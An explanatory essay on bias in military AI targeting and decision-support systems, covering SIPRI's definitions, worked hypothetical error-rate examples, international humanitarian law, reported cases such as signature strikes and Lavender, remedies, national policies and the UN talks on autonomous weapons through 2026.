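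The military systems that matter most here are autonomous weapon systems and decision support systems. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. One example is a drone that circles over an area until its software recognises a radar station, then dives at it. A decision support system informs a human decision, for instance by recommending targets or estimating how many civilians are near a target.

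### SIPRI's two definitions

Researchers at SIPRI have defined bias in military AI twice. In *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, Blanchard and Bruun (2024) proposed a definition that diplomats could share. They defined bias as skewed performance that leads to "unjustifiably different behaviours" depending on characteristics such as race, gender and class, and added that these behaviours "may perpetuate or exacerbate harmful or discriminatory outcomes". SIPRI's August 2025 report describes a biased system as one that is "unintentionally inclined towards or against certain individuals or groups" in a way that is "systemic and unfair". This definition leaves out harm, which the report treats as a possible result of bias.

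Both versions contain two parts of the general harm-based definition: a difference between groups and the lack of a justification. The 2024 version also mentions the risk of harm, though only in an aside. This addition makes little difference for a weapon in use, because an unfair inclination in choosing targets nearly always puts someone at risk. It matters more for a prototype that nobody will use, as with the German research scorecard.

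The word "unintentionally" in the 2025 definition makes a bigger difference. In a speech at the UN, *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, the disarmament campaigner Acheson (2025) warns that developers could deliberately program weapons to attack people with certain markers of identity. The definition does not count this as bias, but the label matters little here because deliberately attacking civilians is a war crime either way. The case is harder if an army's own tests show that a system misidentifies one ethnic group three times as often as others, and the army uses it anyway. The army doesn't want the extra errors, but it knows they will happen. It would be strange if the system stopped being biased once the army had read the test results. Bruun and Bo, who summarized the report for a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, avoid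 this difficulty by writing that bias is "often" unintentional.

"Systemic" is also narrower than it looks. SIPRI uses it for unfairness that results from inequalities in society, as opposed to incidental errors. A heat sensor, for example, might fail to detect people in thick wool cloaks, which only the villagers in one range of hills wear. The fault could arise without any social inequality, so it may not be systemic in this sense. But the villagers are in as much danger as if prejudice had caused it, which is a reason to prefer a definition that requires only that the difference be regular and unjustified.

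### Intended and unintended bias

Some people who work on weapons use "bias" in a neutral sense. SIPRI gives the example of an autonomous weapon programmed to attack one type of enemy tank. Its designers intend it to be biased towards that tank. According to Blanchard and Bruun, writers who want systems to perform reliably tend to use the neutral sense, while writers worried about discrimination tend to use the critical one.

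Diplomats have used both senses of "bias" in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. SIPRI cites a US statement from March 2024 for the view that bias can be intentional and useful, and an Austrian statement from the same session for the view that it is always undesirable. The states that raise the subject still have similar concerns. Nine of them, including Austria, Canada, Germany and Mexico, warned in a joint paper that data-driven systems reproduce existing inequalities.

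Diplomatic texts often avoid the disagreement by referring to "unintended bias", a phrase a state can accept while keeping its tank-seeking weapon. But intention is the wrong test. A preference for tanks is acceptable because enemy tanks are lawful targets, and designers could also intentionally build a weapon that treats all young men as suspects. "Unjustified bias" would separate the two cases better, though states would have to agree on what counts as a justification.

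### Whose harm counts

A weapon trained only on pictures of male fighters may fail to recognise women who fight. SIPRI mentions this case but sets it aside, arguing that missing a lawful target creates no humanitarian risk. Blanchard and Bruun, however, had listed mistaking threats for non-threats among the possible effects of bias.

The later report therefore counts only harm to the people IHL protects, mainly civilians and fighters who have surrendered or are wounded. If a system detects male fighters but misses female ones, the men who are attacked have no complaint under that law, since an army may attack both. This limit is sensible for a legal study, but it leaves out other people the error can harm. A fighter the system misses may go on to kill opposing soldiers or civilians they are defending.

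Missing a fighter and mistaking a civilian for one can have the same cause. A system that has learned that fighters are men will miss female fighters and may be more likely to misidentify male civilians as fighters. Even someone concerned only with civilians should record which fighters the system misses, because a difference in miss rates between men and women suggests that the system is using sex to identify fighters.

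### Civilians taken for fighters

SIPRI describes two ways bias in a targeting system can hurt civilians. The system may mistake them for threats or fail to detect them.

A system is most likely to mistake civilians for threats where fighters wear no uniform. Developers then need proxies for combatant status, which are recorded signs that someone is probably a fighter, such as moving in an armed group or using a prepaid phone. Bruun and Bo point out that many migrant workers also use prepaid phones, and that men with rifles may be hunting or celebrating. According to SIPRI, a system with little data on people with certain disabilities may also interpret their shouting or failure to respond as hostile.

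A hypothetical example shows how such a proxy can mislead. Suppose a city has 90,000 people from a majority group and 10,000 migrant workers, and 0.1% of each group are fighters. Prepaid phones are used by 60% of fighters in each group, 10% of majority civilians and 50% of civilian migrant workers. Citywide, about 14% of civilians use them, so a fighter is 4.3 times as likely as a civilian to have one. A model that learns only this average will treat a prepaid phone as fairly strong evidence that someone is a fighter. But among migrant workers, a fighter is only 1.2 times as likely as a civilian to have one, so the phone is almost no evidence that a migrant worker is a fighter.

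Suppose that, partly for this reason, the full model has a false positive rate of 1% for the majority and 3% for migrant workers, and that it finds nine in ten fighters in each group.

| | Majority | Migrant workers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Fighters | 90 | 10 |
| Fighters flagged | 81 | 9 |
| Civilians flagged | about 900 | about 300 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 8% | 3% |

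Migrant workers are a tenth of the population but bear a quarter of the errors. The model is also dangerous to everyone else, since eleven out of twelve flags in the majority are wrong. Reducing the error rate for migrant workers to 1% would remove the bias and prevent about 200 wrong flags. Halving the error rates for both groups would prevent about 600 but leave the bias unchanged. If an army had to choose between these improvements, the second would do more good overall, although migrant workers would benefit more from the first.

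The consequences depend on the kind of system. An autonomous weapon may attack each wrongly flagged person it encounters without human review. With a decision support system, harm follows only if someone acts on the recommendation. Suppose human reviewers reject 90% of the wrong flags in both groups. That leaves 90 people wrongly targeted in the majority and 30 among migrant workers, who still make up a quarter of the total. But reviewers, like the model, may treat prepaid phones as suspicious. If they therefore reject only half of the wrong flags on migrant workers, 150 remain, and a tenth of the population bears more than 60% of the errors. Automation bias could have a similar effect.

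Systems can also misidentify buildings, especially those that are military objectives only because of how people use them. Unlike a weapons depot, which is a military objective by nature, a house becomes one when fighters turn it into a command centre. To recognise that change, a system has to interpret the behaviour of people coming and going. SIPRI's experts warned that it might mistake a local religious practice for enemy activity.

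A weapon may also fail to recognise surrender. Experts at a SIPRI workshop discussed a hypothetical loitering munition, a weapon that waits in the air for a target. It would not attack anyone holding both arms above their head. But people in some places may surrender in other ways, and an injured fighter may be unable to raise both arms. Surrender is also rare compared with other behaviour in war, so developers have few examples to train the system on. Most participants agreed that using a weapon against people would be unlawful if it could not recognise local ways of surrendering.

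### Civilians the system does not detect

Before an attack, planners estimate how many civilians it might hurt. A system that helps them may overlook people who are missing from its training data, such as wheelchair users. It may also use phone activity as a sign that people are present, and so miss those without phones.

Suppose developers calibrate such a system in a prosperous district where 80% of residents have an active phone, so it multiplies the number of active phones by 1.25 to estimate the number of people. In a poorer district where only 40% have one, a building with 50 people in it shows 20 active phones, and the system reports 25 people. A commander who would call off the attack if it endangered more than 30 civilians will let it go ahead. This can happen without anyone classifying the residents as enemies or assessing them individually.

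This kind of error matters most for decision support. An autonomous weapon can also hit people it has not detected, but SIPRI notes that experts widely reject letting such weapons judge whether the expected civilian harm is acceptable. People therefore make that judgement beforehand, sometimes using software.

War also makes old data less accurate. People flee, change their routes and lose their phones. SIPRI cites figures showing that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16% in peacetime to as much as 30% during a conflict. Because of this change, known as data drift, a system that rarely detects wheelchair users would miss more people each year even if its software stayed the same.

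Software that predicts what a weapon will do to people nearby can be wrong even if it counts everyone. Blanchard and Bruun warn that developers may take the male body as the standard, although the same blast can affect children or pregnant women differently. They also imagine a system that learns to recognise protected buildings from Western architecture. It might recognise a church as protected but not another community's place of worship.

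### What the law of war requires

The principle of distinction allows attacks only on fighters, on civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities, and on military objectives. Some of the experts SIPRI consulted think that a very general target profile, the description of what a system should look for, is hard to reconcile with this principle, because the law requires a judgement about each person in context. Others say international humanitarian law gives armies wide discretion to design such profiles. SIPRI takes the middle position that a criterion falls outside the army's discretion if it is unreasonable and leads to systematic and foreseeable errors. On that test, an army that knew how many migrant workers used prepaid phones could not lawfully rely on prepaid phone use alone to identify targets.

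The principle of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The test is what a commander could reasonably expect, so a wrong estimate does not by itself make an attack unlawful. The commander who relied on the count of 25 people may therefore have obeyed this rule, if nobody had reason to know that the system undercounted poor districts.

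Both principles leave room for honest mistakes, so the third principle, precautions in attack, matters more. It requires armies to do everything feasible to verify targets and to take constant care to spare civilians. Negligence can be enough to violate it, even if nobody intended the harm. SIPRI argues that this duty begins well before the attack and probably covers the choice of training data. Developers who used only Western media reports, for example, might fail to meet it. In SIPRI's view, someone who acts on a flawed recommendation without considering possible bias or checking further would violate the duty of precaution rather than the principle of distinction.

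This seems the most promising legal route, because it depends on what the army could have found out. Its weak point is the word "feasible". An army under fire can say it had no time to check, and an army that never tested how its system performs for each group can say it had no warning. The second excuse is worse, since armies can test systems before a war starts.

### The ban on adverse distinction

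IHL also contains a rule against discrimination. It prohibits "adverse distinction" based on race, colour, religion, sex, political opinion, birth or other status, or similar criteria. SIPRI draws on human rights law for four signs that a distinction breaks the rule:

- It treats people unfavourably.
- Others in a relevantly similar situation fare better.
- The difference depends on an identifiable status, such as race or age.
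- It has no objective and reasonable justification.

These criteria are close to the harm-based definition of bias, except that they require an identifiable status. They also cover indirect discrimination. For example, an army that gives all its prisoners the same meals can break the rule if some prisoners' religion forbids the food.

The rule clearly protects prisoners and others in an army's power, but it is unsettled whether it also covers targeting. Some states and experts say it does, but the First Additional Protocol's main rules on how armies may fight, adopted in 1977, do not expressly include it.

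A rule against adverse distinction could matter when errors form a pattern. The principle of distinction is usually applied to one attack at a time. Suppose an army wrongly attacks 120 civilians in the invented city, each after a reasonable check, and 30 of them are migrant workers. A lawyer who examines the attacks separately may find 120 honest mistakes. A rule against adverse distinction would allow a complaint about the whole series, because migrant workers were wrongly attacked at three times the rate of other civilians and nothing justified the difference.

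SIPRI replies in part that the duty of constant care already requires armies to prevent discriminatory effects. If so, the ban would mainly make that duty clearer. It would still give armies a stronger reason to record civilian harm by group, and without those records no one could see a discriminatory pattern. The ban would not stop an army from attacking an armed group whose members all belong to one ethnicity, as critics might fear, because being a fighter is an objective reason for an attack and fighters are not in the same situation as civilians.

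### Surveillance and aid

Armies also use AI to decide whom to watch. Blanchard and Bruun describe a data set that correctly records where an army has found terrorist cells. If the army watched some communities more closely than others, a model trained on these records can start the same feedback loop as in predictive policing. However, the people the model singles out may face an air strike as well as a search.

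Relief agencies and armies can use similar models to distribute aid. A model trained on social media or mobile phone data may rate need as lower where use is light, and so direct aid to places with heavy use. The poorest households can then be harmed twice, because strike planners and aid programmes both overlook people with no phone signal.

### What is documented

Most of the cases so far are hypothetical. For the 2025 report, SIPRI reviewed the literature, interviewed five experts and held a two-day workshop with 15 others, who worked through invented scenarios. This is good evidence of what specialists consider likely, but not of how often such errors happen. Armies do not normally publish error rates by ethnicity, sex or disability. Civilian audits such as *Gender Shades*, which used portrait photographs, make the danger plausible, but drone images are very different.

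The best-documented military assumption about a group predates current AI systems and came from people. In May 2012 the New York Times reported that the Obama administration, when counting drone casualties, in effect treated all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. In 2016 the Director of National Intelligence denied that the government counted all such men this way.

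If an army counted every man it killed as a fighter, its records would be a poor basis for training or testing a model. Suppose strikes kill 100 people, of whom 40 are fighters, 40 are civilian men and 20 are women and children. The records would show 20 civilian deaths instead of 60. A model trained on them would treat the 40 civilian men as correct targets, and a test against the same records would score this as accurate. Finding the error would require another source of information about who died.

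American forces also carried out "signature strikes", attacks on people whose identity they did not know but whose behaviour fitted a pattern. In 2013 the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller judged some of the reported patterns legally adequate, such as handling explosives, but not others, such as being a man of military age in an area of known terrorist activity. Acheson says that signature strikes caused thousands of civilian casualties and warns that developers could write the same patterns into autonomous weapons. Official figures for drone strikes outside war zones are far lower, at 64 to 116 civilian deaths from 2009 to 2015. However, they do not separate signature strikes from others, and they depend on the government's own judgement of who was a combatant.

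The most detailed account of an AI targeting system is Yuval Abraham's report on Lavender, published in +972 Magazine in April 2024. Six Israeli intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, told him that the Israeli army used Lavender to rate how likely people in Gaza were to be militants, and that at one stage it had marked up to 37,000 people. The signs it used reportedly included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses. Many civilians also change phones and addresses when they have to flee a war. One source said that the training data had included civil defence workers labelled as Hamas operatives, which would be measurement bias.

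According to the officers, the army knew from a sample that about one in ten of Lavender's identifications was wrong. If both figures are right, the system wrongly identified some 3,700 people. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their military wings. This check would catch every woman flagged by mistake, but no men. Acheson regards treating all men as militants as a form of gender-based violence. Judged by harm, civilian men had less protection from the system's mistakes than civilian women, although many women and children would also die if the army bombed a wrongly chosen man at home.

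The Israeli army rejected this account, saying it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described the program as a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently to verify that an attack would be lawful. In both accounts, software helped analysts with information about suspected militants, but they differ on how far the analysts relied on it. Outsiders lack the records of individual decisions needed to settle this. Even the officers' account includes no error rates for different groups of Palestinians, so it supports a complaint about the treatment of men more strongly than one about displaced people, for example.

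### Remedies and what they cost

SIPRI considers it impossible to remove all bias and recommends reducing both the bias and the harm it can do. One step is to train a system on data from the place where the army will use it, including data on local minorities, dialects and family structures. But the army must collect those data from the people who live there. To learn how migrant workers use their phones, for example, it has to identify them and monitor their calls. That invades their privacy, and a database of a minority's members endangers them if the army, or whoever captures the database, later turns against them.

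A cultural adviser can tell developers that people fire rifles at weddings, or that migrant workers buy prepaid phones, without needing a file on any individual. Developers could then remove phone type from the model's inputs or give it less weight. SIPRI recommends such advisers and more diverse teams, though it warns that diversity achieves little if the new members cannot change decisions. Advisers can help only with differences they know about, so testing is still necessary.

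Buyers can ask to see the training data, and some government representatives told SIPRI that they would never buy a system without seeing it. But companies often treat their data as a trade secret, and many military systems now build on general models that private firms trained for other purposes. Some technical experts also doubt that anyone can sufficiently audit a complex learned model.

Human review is a standard safeguard for decision support systems, but it takes time. The model in the invented city flags about 1,290 people. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review them all in just over seven hours. If two analysts each spent an hour on every case, the review would take about 2,580 working hours, more than a year of one person's time. Armies buy these systems largely for speed, so a review thorough enough to find biased recommendations removes part of the reason for having them.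 The slower review may still be better if the alternative is to approve names that are mostly wrong.

People have to exercise control over autonomous weapons in advance. Most of the experts SIPRI consulted opposed using them in populated areas and wanted to limit them to objectives that are military by nature. Bruun and Bo give clearly identifiable military objects in places without civilians as an example of a low-risk target. A weapon restricted in this way does not have to recognise how people celebrate, worship or surrender, so it needs no extra data about local people. Of the remedies, this limit depends least on finding the bias first, but it would rule out attacks on fighters without uniforms in towns, which some armies will regard as too restrictive.

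Acheson goes further and argues for keeping AI out of military systems altogether, on the grounds that the harms are well known and the benefits so far only asserted. Supporters, including the data-analysis company Palantir, say that decision-support software can help armies assess civilian harm. Human analysts also misjudge people, as the assumption about military-age males suggests, so software could in principle improve on them. An army could test whether its system does so by running it on past cases with known outcomes and comparing the system's errors for each group with those of its analysts.

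### National policies

The US Department of Defense adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, and its directive on autonomous weapons repeated them in January 2023. The principles include a promise, quoted by Blanchard and Bruun, to "take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities". The directive was still current in February 2026, when OpenAI's contract with the department cited it.

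By then, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had issued an AI strategy, in January 2026, which says that diversity, equity and inclusion have no place in the department and bars it from using models with ideological "tuning". The strategy does not withdraw the 2023 promise, and it gives no reason to oppose teaching a system to recognise dark-skinned civilians, which is a matter of accuracy. But a contractor may now hesitate to propose tests by race or sex, in case an official takes them for the kind of work the strategy condemns, so the incentive to carry out the promise seems to have weakened.

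Britain's June 2022 policy links bias directly to harm. One of its five principles, "bias and harm mitigation", requires those responsible for a system to reduce the risk of unintended biases or harms from it. Blanchard and Bruun quote its particular concern about "discriminatory outcomes resulting from algorithmic bias or skewed data sets". The Ministry of Defence turned the principles into more detailed internal rules in November 2024.

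NATO's 2021 AI strategy lists bias mitigation among six principles of responsible use and commits the alliance to minimizing unintended bias in AI applications and data sets. The alliance revised the strategy in 2024 and kept the principles. All three policies refer to unintended bias, but none sets a maximum difference in error rates or requires an army to publish its results.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

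SIPRI complained in August 2025 that states often raised bias at the UN talks but left it out of the documents they agreed on. But a draft from that December by the group of government experts, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), says that states should take measures against "unintended bias, including bias in data sets", and against automation bias. A UN transcript records a delegation supporting both provisions in a later version of the text. In another, Mexico gives possible algorithmic bias as a reason to test weapons in realistic conditions.

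The December draft says only that states "should" take these steps "in addition to their legal obligations", which suggests that the steps are not themselves legal duties. Bruun and Bo argue that they may be, because IHL already requires armies to minimize harm to civilians. *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the experts in March by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, asked them to delete the phrase and make the steps binding.

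Another provision in the same draft from the GGE on LAWS might do more to reduce bias, although it doesn't mention bias. It says states should confine autonomous weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects. A weapon confined this way would not need to judge whether a person looks or behaves like a fighter.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes it as a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, although it did not reflect all the progress made. In response, the member states agreed in November to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draft them, the Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. They did not decide whether the rules will be binding. JURIST's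 *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition.

The decision creates no new duty to prevent bias. States that want one, such as Ireland, have two years to argue for it, and any provision they obtain may be only a recommendation. Until then, armies have only the general rules of IHL and any policies their own governments have adopted.

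Even a binding text might not cover the systems that have caused the most concern. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes the final report's description of a lethal autonomous weapon, which must be able to identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". A program that recommends names to an officer does not meet this description by itself. Sari argues that the wording could extend to data-processing systems that can feed an autonomous weapon, and that states might then have to review them as parts of a weapon. Whether the experts intended this is unclear. If they did not, the program would fall outside the rules as long as an officer approved each recommendation, even after only 20 seconds.
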